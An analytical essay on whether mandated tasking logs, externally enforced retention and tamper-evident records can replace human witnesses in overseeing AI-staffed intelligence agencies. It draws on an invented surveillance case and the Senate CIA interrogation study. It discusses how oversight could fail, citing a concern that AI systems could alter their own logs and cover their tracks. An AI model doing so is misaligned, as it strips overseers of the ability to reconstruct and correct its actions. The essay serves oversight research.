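# Can records and audit trails replace human witnesses in government agencies staffed by AI?

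## What human witnesses do, and what is proposed in their place

An investigator who wants to know what a government agency did can read documents, such as memos, emails and automatic computer logs, and question the officials who did the work or were close enough to notice it. Courts, legislative committees and inspectors general (officials who investigate an agency and are partly independent of its head) rely on both documents and testimony, because each makes up for faults in the other. A memo can contradict an official's self-serving recollection, and a clerk can explain that somebody wrote the memo a week later to cover up what had happened.

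AI systems now do some of the work that officials used to do. An AI-staffed agency is a government body where AI systems do the work under the direction of a few people. It would still have documents, perhaps more than before, since software can log every step it takes, but it would lose most of its potential witnesses. The question of whether documents can make up for the missing witnesses applies to any part of government. It is hardest to answer for secret intelligence agencies, where the public never sees the work and secrecy rules keep most outsiders away from the files.

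### An invented case

In an invented case, a legislator has been holding up the budget of an American intelligence agency. One evening the agency head tells the agency's AI agents to compile a file on whom the legislator's staff call, where they travel and what they owe. These agents are programs, built on language models, that can search databases, write documents and pass work to one another. They divide up the work, search the agency's holdings and some commercial data, and deliver thirty pages before morning. The agency head reads the pages, and no other official takes part at any stage.

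In a human-staffed agency, carrying out the same order would have involved five people, all of whom would have known about it. An analyst would have run the searches, and a database administrator might have wondered why somebody on a foreign desk wanted the phone records of Americans. A lawyer would have looked for a legal basis, or noticed that nobody had asked for one. A fourth person would have edited the file, and a fifth would have carried it upstairs. Any of them could also have refused. Refusal is a separate check from bearing witness, and some critics argue that AI staffing removes it.

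### Six things a witness supplies

A human witness is a person who took part in an agency's work, or saw it, and can later report it or answer questions about it. Most never report anything or expect to, but they are still useful to an investigator in six ways.

Human witnesses see and hear things that nobody writes down. An agency head may give an analyst an order in a corridor, or say "you know what I need" and convey the rest by tone of voice.

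Employees also remember things their employer would rather lose. An agency can shred a file or let a mailbox expire, but it cannot erase the memory of an employee, who keeps it after changing jobs or retiring and sometimes testifies in court. Memory is a poor archive because it fades and people shade it in their own favour, but it has the great advantage that the agency does not hold it.

Human witnesses also come forward unasked, and many inquiries would never begin if they didn't. People outside an agency can't request a file they have never heard of. An uneasy analyst who calls the inspector general reveals that the file exists and can usually suggest where to look.

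Witnesses can answer follow-up questions during an inquiry, which documents cannot do. Suppose an investigator asks the lawyer whether the file went to superiors before or after the legal review, and gets an odd reply. The investigator can ask again in a different way, then ask the editor about the lawyer's reply. Investigators learn much of what they find through this back-and-forth, because they seldom know at the start which questions to ask.

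Witnesses can also explain intent. The searches would look the same whether the agency head wanted leverage over the legislator or feared that a foreign service had recruited a staffer. People who were in the room can describe how the agency head spoke about the legislator, what the agency head wanted to see first, and whether anyone mentioned a foreign service. They can misjudge the agency head's motive, but investigators have few better ways to determine it.

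Sixth, superiors are more careful when someone else knows what they are doing, even if that person never speaks. If nobody else is in the room, the agency head runs no risk that someone will talk. If the five people are there, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. These numbers are only an illustration, and the real risk might be much lower, because colleagues who share a loyalty or a fear do not decide independently.

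People fail at all six. They keep quiet to protect their careers, misremember, and lie for superiors they admire. In secret agencies, they have signed agreements that make it a crime to talk to an unauthorized person. A substitute for witnesses therefore has to match what real employees do, which is a lower standard than perfect recall and courage.

### How far AI staffing has gone

American intelligence agencies are, by their own public account, still well short of the invented case, though they are moving towards it. The best-known step is the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) first use of AI to generate an intelligence report, which its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced on April 9, 2026.

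It is unclear how much the AI did alone. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as "written without human involvement". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relying on Politico's reporting, called it fully autonomous. Defense One's longer account of the speech, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), says only that AI generated the report, which would also be true if a person had commissioned, checked and approved it.

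Even on the strongest reading, the CIA may not have been first. Before its announcement, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, was already circulating products labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense reported in *‘No human hands’* that the label distinguishes machine analysis of an image from machine distribution of the result, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director at the time. An NGA spokesperson added that software fills in the label from information about the product. The label is a small working example of a machine-made record of machine work, but Whitworth's description doesn't mention who asked for the product or why.

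The CIA plans to use AI for more than single reports. Semafor reported that Ellis expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against the agency's professional standards and flag trends for analysts to review. Defense One reported that the agency ran more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, and that Ellis expects officers to be managing teams of AI agents within a decade, with AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

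Ellis has given mixed signals about staffing. In September 2026 he said he wants the CIA to be "an elite workforce" and "a minimal workforce" in five years, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. In the same speech he announced the largest class of new operations officers in twenty years. Operations officers recruit and run foreign sources, so this hiring is little indication of how many analysts the agency plans to keep. In the invented case, the analysts and their support staff are the ones who have disappeared.

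The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, is also reorganising, with plans for a new mission centre for AI. The centre is due to start in October 2026 and be fully operational by January 2027, according to an unnamed source cited in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to sift data "much faster" than the days or weeks it now takes.

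In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered intelligence and military agencies to speed up their use of AI and withdrew the earlier presidential memorandum on the subject. CIA director John Ratcliffe argued that his agency cannot wait for a "risk-free approach", according to *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

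The accountability section of the president's order forbids unlawful surveillance and holds agency heads responsible for compliance at every level of command. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, dismissed the order's assurances about constitutional rights and privacy as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The invented case raises a more specific problem, because the person the order holds responsible is the person under suspicion. The order's public text does not require logs, audit trails or records of what officials tell AI systems to do. It does call for a governance policy with reporting requirements and for a classified annex, both within 90 days, and either could contain such a rule.

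The order also limits AI suppliers, the one outside party that might refuse to go along. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system they depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. An intelligence agency has good operational reasons to want this, but it also means that a supplier who disliked a use of its model could not stop that use by switching the model off.

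An investigator learns about a senior official's decision mainly from the subordinates who ran the searches and typed the drafts, and the CIA plans to give that work to AI. In April, Ellis said of the agency's new AI tools, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," and The Decoder reported his assurance that people will go on making the important decisions. Even if he is right, investigators could lose those witnesses. In the invented case, too, a person made the decision, since it was the agency head's.

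Martin's essay *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's own journal, helps explain why this is easy to overlook. It describes intelligence as fundamentally a form of delegation, in which decision-makers have an intelligence service observe the world for them and interpret what it finds. Nobody designed this arrangement to produce witnesses, but it did, because until recently only people could do the work.

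### The proposal

The proposed substitute has three parts: mandated tasking logs, retention enforced from outside, and tamper-evident storage.

A log is a machine-made, time-ordered list of events in a computer system, such as an account signing in at 21:04 and opening a file at 21:06. Engineers keep logs mostly to find faults, and these logs seldom record why something was done. A tasking log would also record who instructed an AI system, in what words, and under what authority, and what the system then did. Making the log mandatory matters as much as what it records, because an agency head who can switch it off can keep the most important instructions out of it.

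The tasking log would be the core of an audit trail, the set of logs and documents from which an outsider can reconstruct an action and identify the people responsible. The trail also includes door-badge entries, emails and the databases' own access logs. These records come from separate systems, so an investigator can check one against another.

Keeping a log is a separate problem from making it. The custodian of a record is whoever physically holds it and can alter, withhold or destroy it. In the invented case, the custodian works for the agency head. In US law, a federal record is recorded information that an agency must keep until an approved rule, called a retention schedule, allows its destruction. Whether the log of an AI session counts as a federal record is a separate legal question. Under the proposal, an overseer outside the agency's chain of command, such as a court, a legislative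 committee or an inspector general, would enforce the retention rule. The overseer could hold a second copy of the log, or only require the agency to get its consent before deleting anything. With only a consent requirement, a custodian willing to break the law could still destroy the only copy, whereas a second copy held by the overseer would survive.

Tamper-evident storage makes secret edits to a log detectable. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from data and that changes if any part of the data changes. Each night the agency would calculate a hash of the day's log and give it to, say, a court. This hash is a commitment, meaning that it fixes the content of the log without revealing it. If the court asks for the log two years later, it can calculate the hash again, and the two hashes will not match if anyone has altered even one word. This does not prevent alteration,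 and if the agency has destroyed the log, the court cannot recover the contents from the hash. The court would still know that a log for that day once existed.

The parts depend on one another. A commitment may prove only that something is missing unless retention is enforced, and an edited version may be kept for decades if there was no commitment to the original. Both are of little use if the original log left out who gave the order.

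Secrecy complicates all three. Classification is the government's system for marking information whose disclosure could damage national security and restricting it to people with official clearance and a need to know it. An overseer might therefore hold a log that nobody on its staff is allowed to open. There is also reason to worry about extra copies. In November 2026, news broke of an intrusion into an unclassified system that CIA analysts used to study public material such as news reports and social media posts. *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*, published by IBTimes UK, reported security experts' warning that the analysts' searches alone could reveal what American intelligence was interested in. A tasking log would be a far more complete record of those interests, and every copy held outside the agency adds another place it could be stolen from.

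### What an investigator would need to learn

Two years after the evening in the invented case, a newspaper prints a detail about one staffer's debts that few people could have known. An inspector general opens an inquiry. To establish what happened, the investigator would need to learn:

- whether a file existed at all, and whether there were others, on other legislators
- who gave the order: the agency head in person, or somebody using the agency head's account
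- the exact words of the order and of every later correction, including anything said aloud or sent from another device
- what legal authority the agency head claimed at the time, if any
- which databases the agents searched, and whose private information they opened
- whether any agent objected or declined, and what the agency head typed in reply
- what the finished file contained, and how it differed from the drafts
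- who else saw it, on a screen, on paper or by word of mouth, and what they did with it
- why the agency head wanted it
- whether the surviving records are complete and, if they are not, who removed the rest and under what rule

The agency head can say there was a tip that a foreign service was courting someone in the legislator's office, and that the decent thing was to investigate quietly, without spreading suspicion among colleagues. The searches, their timing and the thirty pages fit that account as well as they fit the other one. An investigator would normally test it by asking the analyst whether anyone had mentioned a foreign service that evening, but can't do so here because no analyst was involved.

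## Arguments that records can or cannot stand in for people

The inspector general in the invented case has no analyst to question, only the agency's computer records. Most legal scholars who have written about AI in the executive branch think the loss of human witnesses would be serious. They worry more about whether anyone would start an inquiry than about how an investigator would finish it.

### How abuses come to light

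*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by a group of legal scholars in Lawfare, lists American scandals that it says came to light only because an insider spoke up: the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks and Operation Fast and Furious, a bungled investigation of gun trafficking. The paper argues that AI systems won't speak up by default, because the government will have engineered them to guard its secrets. Officials who notice this difference may then give their most controversial work to AI. If they do, an agency could automate a tenth of its work and lose far more than a tenth of its useful witnesses.

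The list contains only scandals that came out, so it can't show how often employees knew of an abuse and kept quiet. "Solely" is also too strong. The Pentagon Papers and the Snowden leaks consisted of documents that an insider had copied, and the government could have denied a bare accusation much more easily. In each case, the insider knew where to look and decided to disclose, and the documents supplied the proof.

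The scholars ask whether designers could build some of that decision into government AI systems. The systems might report wrongdoing to Congress "in appropriate cases", send real-time updates to designated committees, or comply with subpoenas automatically. A less ambitious option is that other AI systems might audit them without revealing sensitive information. The article is a research agenda and leaves these questions open.

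Automatic reporting is the closest substitute for a phone call from an uneasy analyst, but someone would have to define in advance which cases to report. A definition broad enough to cover a file on a legislator's staff would also cover much legitimate counterintelligence work, and experiments would be needed to find out whether a model could tell the two apart. Automatic compliance with subpoenas would help only once a committee knew enough to issue one.

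### Conditions set before deployment

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) argues that Congress should act before the government switches an AI system on. He writes that AI systems would not fear prosecution or suffer crises of conscience, and that they could act in unison while "meticulously covering their tracks". A system with wide access to an agency's computers might be able to alter the logs of its own work.

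Under his proposal, Congress would designate certain government functions as "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI from them by default. To lift the ban for a particular system, the president would submit a detailed description of it, including its safeguards, authorised users, permitted and forbidden purposes, and means of oversight. Congress would amend the plan and vote on it as ordinary legislation. Officials who wilfully deployed an unapproved system, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress could also require regular reports, which other AI systems might produce automatically, and could make the approval void if the agency broke its terms.

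O'Keefe's candidates for protection include domestic intelligence-gathering and analysis, which would cover a file on an American legislator's staff. But in the invented case, the agents were already running in an intelligence agency, and such a law might not cover that agency's foreign work. The agency head could give them a new instruction without a new deployment. Congress would need a log of instructions to detect this, and it could use prior approval to demand one, since an agency that refused would not get the system. O'Keefe concedes that gridlock in Congress is perhaps the most compelling objection to his plan, and he proposes a new congressional office with technical experts and cleared staff to help Congress cope.

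Congress could also use its control of spending to require records. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, imagines an AI adviser built for the president personally. He suggests that Congress could forbid spending on it unless it creates and preserves prompts, outputs and logs. This is close to a mandatory tasking log, though it would cover only the president's use. He also points out that the president's deliberations with the model raise issues of executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some advice confidential. Even a complete log could therefore be withheld.

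Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, addresses a more extreme danger, that a few people might use AI to seize control of a country. Its advice on logging is mostly for AI developers. It recommends that they log how people use their systems and review the logs afterwards, as well as training models to refuse and monitoring use in real time, because some misuse looks innocent in any single session and becomes apparent only over many. It also recommends that reviewers know each user's role and duties. In the invented case, a search of Americans' phone records looks much odder once the reviewer knows it came from a foreign desk.

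For AI that is powerful at strategy and general office work, the report recommends giving trusted outsiders the same access as the head of state. Failing that, they should at least be able to monitor how the AI is used, with logs and transcripts "saved and shared with multiple trusted actors". These actors could include auditors, legislators from several parties, officials of trusted foreign governments and journalists. An intelligence agency would never send its logs to journalists, but it could send them to more than one cleared body so that none held the only copy.

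Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. A request for a thirty-page file on a legislator's staff would probably not trigger such an alert. In case these measures fail, they recommend strong legal protection for human whistleblowers. But an agency that has replaced most of its staff with AI has lost most of its potential whistleblowers.

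A tasking log has another weakness if nobody gives an order. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that presidents have always had more authority on paper than in practice, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, some of whom delay, misread or quietly resist instructions. He imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts that would check every memo in the executive branch against the president's priorities. It could also supply a presidential opinion on subjects the president had never considered. Rozenshtein suggests that the friction such a model would remove protects the country from tyranny. He adds that secrecy combined with AI that nobody can explain would defeat outside oversight, a problem the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box".

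Such a model could infer the president's wishes and turn an agency against the president's opponents without any instruction that a log could record. Investigators could still examine the model and its training material, but they would be looking for a tendency, which is much harder to attribute to one person than an order is.

### The case for the log

Most employees neither resist nor speak up, yet these scholars tend to compare the AI system with those who do. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe the sociologist Max Weber's ideal official, who carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". In return, officials get secure careers and carry little personal blame for what they do within the rules. A log should be compared with this official, whose memory is partial and self-serving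 and whom a superior can easily frighten.

Logs have some advantages over witnesses. A log preserves the exact words of an instruction, where a witness would give the gist. It covers dull sessions as thoroughly as dramatic ones, which helps when nobody realised at the time which would matter. It also isn't subject to the pressure someone might put on a witness before a hearing, such as a hint that the witness could lose a pension. Courts already accept some records without a witness. In Vanderbilt University's *How to cross examine a machine in court* (2019), the law professor Edward Cheng gives the example of a shop receipt, which a court will accept without hearing from the cashier because it comes from a regular business process.

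Schmitz and Bryson go further and argue that AI can make a bureaucracy easier to understand from outside. Earlier computer systems gave agencies searchable records of who decided what, and AI could extend this. They use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears because people mistakenly assign it to a machine, and they blame these on design decisions in both the technology and the institution that uses it. They argue that officials don't need to understand a model's inner workings as long as they can check its outputs against its inputs. Punishing software serves no purpose, so responsibility has to end with a human being, and only one is available in the invented case.

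A log is complete only within its scope, and somebody chooses that scope. If logging starts when the agency head signs in, it misses a phone call made ten minutes earlier. Schmitz and Bryson themselves caution that digital systems are not guaranteed to produce the records needed for accountability, or to store them in a form that nobody can alter. They also value the variety of moral outlooks among officials, which allows some to question instructions or blow the whistle, and they warn that AI could reduce that variety. Their defence of AI in government therefore assumes that the agency keeps a human staff.

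### Cross-examining a machine

Even a complete and unaltered log can mislead. *Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) opens with the case of a man whom American officers arrested near the Mexican border in 2003. Prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the United States, but he said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had read the coordinates from a GPS device and entered them into Google Earth, which placed a marker north of the border. The appeals court allowed the marker as evidence because a machine had placed it. The court accepted that a marker placed by hand would have been classic hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as true, which courts usually exclude because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it.

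Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks courts should examine the credibility of some machine evidence much as they examine a witness's. Human statements carry four "hearsay dangers": insincerity, ambiguity, memory loss and misperception. Machine evidence carries "black box dangers," even though machines don't have a dishonest character or lose their memory in the human sense. A machine can be programmed to give false output, and its output can also be vague or rest on a faulty analysis of what happened. Some of these errors come from the people who design the machine, enter its data or operate it, and others come from wear or surrounding conditions.

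Having the programmer testify doesn't solve the problem, because the programmer didn't see the event. Roth cites a case in which a machine had tested a blood sample for drugs and the technicians could only refer to the data it had printed. Human experts who read out a machine's results can give a "veneer of scrutiny" while the machine goes largely untested.

She proposes several alternatives to cross-examination. Rules could govern how the machine is tested and operated before any dispute arises. Before trial, the opposing side could run the machine with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypotheticals to an expert, and could see its earlier outputs and, if necessary, its source code. At trial, lawyers could point to the machine's inconsistencies or its makers' bias. Courts might also call the people who entered the data to testify, or require other evidence to support the results of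 riskier machines.

Her scheme fits some parts of a tasking log better than others. Roth exempts machines that merely pass on what a person said, and the agency head's typed order falls into that group. But if the AI system had added the entry "purpose: counterintelligence" by itself, that would be a claim by the machine, and someone should test it. An overseer could give the same model the same order without mentioning a foreign service and see whether the label changed. This would require the exact version of the model and the data available to it that evening, which a simple list of events would not preserve. The test would also show only how the model assigns labels, not why the agency head wanted the file.

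Investigators may not think to test the label. Roth, in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, warns that algorithmic tools can seem more reliable than they are because they appear objective. Cheng sees a similar problem with receipts and other business records, which get what Vanderbilt University calls "something of a free pass" because the parties have no equivalent of cross-examination.

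Human testimony also needs better tests than it gets. In *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to Cheng and Nunn, Roth argues that the tools they propose for machines, such as wider disclosure before trial, would be equally useful for human witnesses. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she extends this criticism to second-hand statements from people who are not in court. A log may therefore be useful even when a witness is available, because an investigator can check the witness's memory against it.

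American courts are still working on a rule that would address a small part of this question. The version of Federal Rule of Evidence 707 published for comment in August 2025 would apply to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. If a human would have to qualify as an expert to give the same conclusion, the machine's output would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The drafting committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some critics feared that the rule would burden routine evidence such as location data. Others thought it too narrow because it would not cover fakes whose AI origin a party denied. The Justice Department later predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation"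 in a 13-page letter described in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action for now. It reported that the hearsay rule probably doesn't help, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". Its new draft applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated". The draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, allows other proof in exceptional cases, and requires notice to the other side. In June the committee's parent body sent the rule back for more study. At a hearing on October 15, expert panels struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

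Rule 707 would probably do little for the oversight of a secret agency even if the courts adopted it. It concerns evidence at trial, and few intelligence abuses reach trial. It would also rarely apply to timestamps and typed orders, which are not the kind of thing an expert testifies to. Where it did apply, it would put the burden on whoever offered the evidence. That might be a prosecutor using an agency's log against the agency's head, and the only experts who understood the system might work for the agency.

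### Some illustrative arithmetic

As an illustration, if ten officials know about an abuse and each independently has a 5% chance of coming forward, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A log exposes the abuse only if four steps all succeed. The table gives the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, for a weak system and a much better one.

| Step | Weak system | Strong system |
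|---|---|---|
| The log captures the order | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The record survives | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| An overseer can get access to it | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Someone reads it and acts | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All four | about 13% | about 53% |

Only one of ten witnesses has to succeed, whereas a log fails if any single step fails. The weak system fails mainly at the last two steps. Perfect capture and survival would raise its overall chance of success only from 13% to 15%, because overseers would still be unable to open half the records and would still neglect most of the others. Better engineering therefore achieves little unless someone outside has both the right and a reason to read the log.

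Both calculations assume that officials decide independently, which would not hold if they shared a fear of speaking. Suppose that nine times out of ten everyone is too frightened to speak, and that the rest of the time each official has an even chance of speaking. Each official still comes forward 5% of the time, but the chance of exposure falls to about 10%. If all ten always act alike, it falls to 5%, the same as with a single official.

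The log calculation has a different problem. Links between its steps can raise the average chance of success, since an agency that keeps careful logs may also be willing to open them, but such agencies probably have the least to hide. The chance that matters is the one for an agency that does have something to hide, and it can be very low if one custodian holds the only log and answers to the suspect. A survival rate of 99% may be accurate for ordinary records but tell us nothing about incriminating ones. If the agency head would have an incriminating log destroyed nine times out of ten, the strong system's 53% chance of success drops to about 5%. The overseer's second copy would prevent this, provided the agency head cannot also pressure the overseer.

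### What logging does to the people who remain

An agency could keep both logs and witnesses, and each can make the other more useful. An analyst who accuses the agency head can point to a log entry instead of relying on being believed. The analyst can also tell an overseer which of several million entries to read. If such a tip raised the probability of the last step in the weak system from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance of exposure through the log would rise from 13% to about 38%.

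An audit trail can also help an agency find out who leaked information. If a newspaper reports a staffer's debts, for example, the agency can look up everyone who opened the file that mentions them. If forty people opened it, the leaker has some cover, but if only three did, the agency can quickly question them all. AI staffing increases a leaker's risk of being identified even without better logs, because fewer people could have known the information.

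Rozenshtein describes a related case in which the government used AI to read federal employees' messages in bulk. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed them options that included deferred resignation. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, used a Meta language model to sort the replies. After a later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, the group used AI to assess whether their work was "mission critical". Rozenshtein argues that the same technology could scan every work email and chat message for loyalty or dissent, and that the Constitution permits most such surveillance because federal employees can expect little privacy at work. The case doesn't involve a search for a leaker, and Rozenshtein doesn't measure whether employees became more guarded.

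A fairly small drop in officials' willingness to speak could cancel the benefit of a weak log. In the illustration, ten officials without a log expose the abuse about 40% of the time. Adding the weak log raises this to about 48% if the officials remain as willing to speak and the two routes are independent. But if fear of being traced cuts each official's chance of coming forward from 5% to 2.5%, the combined figure is only 32%, which is worse than having no log. The weak log helps only if each official's chance stays above about 3.7%. The strong log alone exposes the abuse more often than the ten officials do without a log, as long as its generous assumptions about access and readers hold. Logging might also make some people more willing to speak, since a record could back them up, and this arithmetic doesn't show which effect is larger.

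Scholars writing in Lawfare ask whether AI tools could give whistleblowers an anonymous, untraceable way to reach inspectors general and Congress. Such a channel could hide the message and its sender, but the access log would still list everyone who had opened the file the whistleblower disclosed. One remedy would be to let only the overseer see those names and require the agency's security staff to request them case by case. The agency could reasonably object, because its security staff use the same records to look for spies.

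## Past investigations that had records without witnesses, or witnesses without records

Nobody has yet had to investigate an agency staffed by AI, but investigators have sometimes had to work from an agency's files without testimony from its staff, or from testimony with few files. The largest inquiry based on files alone is the US Senate Intelligence Committee's study of how the CIA held and interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

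### Six million pages and no interviews

In March 2009 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation program. Over almost four years, a small staff read more than six million pages of cables (messages between the field and headquarters), emails, memos, contracts and other papers. Their full report of about 6,700 pages stayed classified. In December 2014 the committee published its findings and a summary of some 500 pages as *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). In a speech that day, *CIA Oversight Report* (2014), Senate majority leader Reid said that only the two congressional intelligence committees could have investigated the CIA, not the press, other senators or outside organisations.

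The staff interviewed nobody, for reasons that Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, explained to the Senate. John Durham, a special prosecutor, was already investigating the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. In August 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder widened that investigation to cover the interrogations themselves. Anyone who spoke to the committee therefore risked adding to a criminal case against themselves. The Justice Department refused to coordinate the two inquiries, and the CIA would not instruct its employees to take part.

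The committee's Republican members stopped working on the study soon afterwards. In *Minority Views*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) pointed out that the study's terms of reference had called for interviews, and that the committee had suspended its earlier inquiry into the tapes rather than proceed without interviews. Saxby Chambliss, the vice chairman, complained in the Congressional Record (2014) that the majority had been left with "a cold documentary record".

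Holder closed the criminal investigation on August 30, 2012, and the committee adopted the study fifteen weeks later. Chambliss and colleagues argue that the committee could have called witnesses in that time. Feinstein writes in her foreword to the study that the research was complete and the text largely final by the time the case closed. Greer (2020), in *Examining the Shortcomings of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 'Torture Report'*, argues that Durham's work on the interrogations really ended in June 2011, which would have left eighteen months. Greer was a CIA lawyer from 2010 to 2018 and had no part in the interrogation programme. He notes that the CIA had no power to stop former employees from talking, and that some had published books about the programme. One of them, Jose Rodriguez, a former head of the agency's Counterterrorism Center, told The Washington Times (2014) it was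 "astonishing" that nobody had contacted him. The criminal case explains why the committee began without interviews, but it is only part of the reason the committee never held any.

The staff did have interviews that the CIA's inspector general and its oral history programme had conducted with more than a hundred officials, either during the interrogation programme or shortly after it ended. Those interviewed included the director George Tenet, Rodriguez, several senior lawyers, interrogators and medical staff. Feinstein said these interviews covered exactly the topics her staff would have asked about.

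Chambliss and colleagues found a contradiction in this defence. The study states that no earlier review had tried to check independently whether the harsh methods produced the intelligence the CIA credited to them. It also says CIA personnel gave the inspector general inaccurate information. They argue that, if so, the old transcripts could hardly replace new interviews. The objection is only partly right, because an inaccurate answer from 2003 is useful evidence once someone can compare it with a cable from the same week. But an investigator can't question a transcript about the discrepancy, and the people who could have responded were alive, and many of them were willing to talk.

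### What the files could prove

The files were enough to establish how the prisoners had been treated. The committee counted at least 119 detainees, 39 of whom had undergone what the CIA called enhanced interrogation techniques. Interrogators kept some awake for up to 180 hours, usually standing or in stress positions. CIA records described the waterboarding of one man, Khalid Shaykh Mohammad, as a "series of near drownings". At one site, guards kept prisoners shackled in complete darkness, and lack of heat probably contributed to a death. Justice Department lawyers had relied on the CIA's descriptions when they judged the programme legal. The committee compared what the CIA had told the department with records like these and found the descriptions inaccurate in important respects.

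The CIA (2013) conceded much of this in its formal response. It agreed that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had held some people under a flawed reading of its legal authority, and had waterboarded more often than it told the Justice Department. It also accepted that it had never properly analysed whether the harsh methods worked, and that it should have held somebody formally accountable for the death.

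In its best-known test, the committee used the order of events to check the CIA's claims about harsh interrogation. The CIA had cited successes such as foiled plots and captured terrorists to show that these methods produced intelligence it could not have got otherwise. The committee's staff took 20 of these cases and used the files to work out what the agency already knew, from whom, and on what date. In some cases, they found no link between the success and anything a detainee had said. In the rest, the information either confirmed something the government already had or came from the detainee before the harsh methods began. The staff judged all 20 claims wrong in fundamental respects.

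The CIA reviewed the same 20 cases and reached very different conclusions. It found that it had repeatedly misdescribed one case, which concerned the American consulate in Karachi. The agency had said that interrogations helped stop a planned attack, when in fact they had revealed plotting that led the consulate to increase its protection. In four other cases, it had used loose language or made errors that did not, in its view, affect the main point. In another four, it had been imprecise once. It called its statements about the remaining 11 consistently accurate. By the CIA's own count, then, the files were enough to reveal some inaccuracy in nine of its 20 chosen successes without the help of a witness.

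### Where the two sides read the same page differently

Some of the remaining disagreement was about a definition rather than missing testimony. In April 2002 the detainee Abu Zubaydah gave FBI agents information that helped identify Jose Padilla, an American whom al-Qaeda had sent to carry out an attack. The committee credited the FBI's patient questioning, because this happened more than three months before the CIA began using the techniques the Justice Department had approved. Chambliss and colleagues replied that interrogators had already deprived Abu Zubaydah of sleep for 126.5 of the previous 136 hours. The two sides disagreed about whether sleep deprivation counts as an enhanced technique before anyone has formally approved it, and an interrogator's opinion wouldn't have settled that.

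Interviews would have helped more with a draft memo by CIA lawyers about the "necessity defence", the argument that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The memo called one use of this defence "novel". The committee thought the lawyers were suggesting it as a way for officials to avoid prosecution for torture. The CIA insisted that they were warning against it, since "novel" meant untested and no American court had accepted the argument. The lawyer who chose the word could have explained it, though after the scandal he would have had good reason to prefer the CIA's reading. Chambliss and colleagues blamed the committee's quotation, which they said had joined separate pieces of the memo. If they were right, the committee could have avoided the mistake by reading the memo carefully, without interviewing anyone.

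The committee's conclusions were weaker when it inferred from the files that something had not happened. It stated that CIA officers did no research on successful interrogation methods while the White House was drafting the order that authorised the detentions. Chambliss and colleagues asked how anyone could know that without speaking to the officers. They noted that the staff had initially requested the emails of only 64 people, for a programme that employed hundreds over eight years. The committee also reported that, according to CIA records, no CIA officer briefed President George W. Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006. By then the CIA had already used them on 38 of the 39 detainees. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he was briefed in 2002, and Chambliss and colleagues thought the records contradictory and incomplete on this point. Either Bush misremembered, or the six million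 pages of records contained no reliable account of an important briefing.

The same temptation would be stronger for someone reading a tasking log, because a log looks complete. A careless investigator could take a missing entry as proof that the agency head had not discussed the legislator with anyone.

The parties disagreed most about intent. According to Good Morning America, the CIA replied that deliberate deception on the scale alleged would have required "a years-long conspiracy" involving leaders at every level and many analysts. Greer similarly argues that the staff found no message in 6.3 million pages of files telling anybody to keep to a false story. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since people who agree to mislead Congress don't usually write it down. But the committee could show only that officials' statements conflicted with what the agency knew, which could also have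 happened if the officials had been careless or badly briefed. Greer criticises the committee for not seriously exploring whether the mistakes were honest. The obvious way to do that would have been to ask the people who gave the briefings what they had read beforehand.

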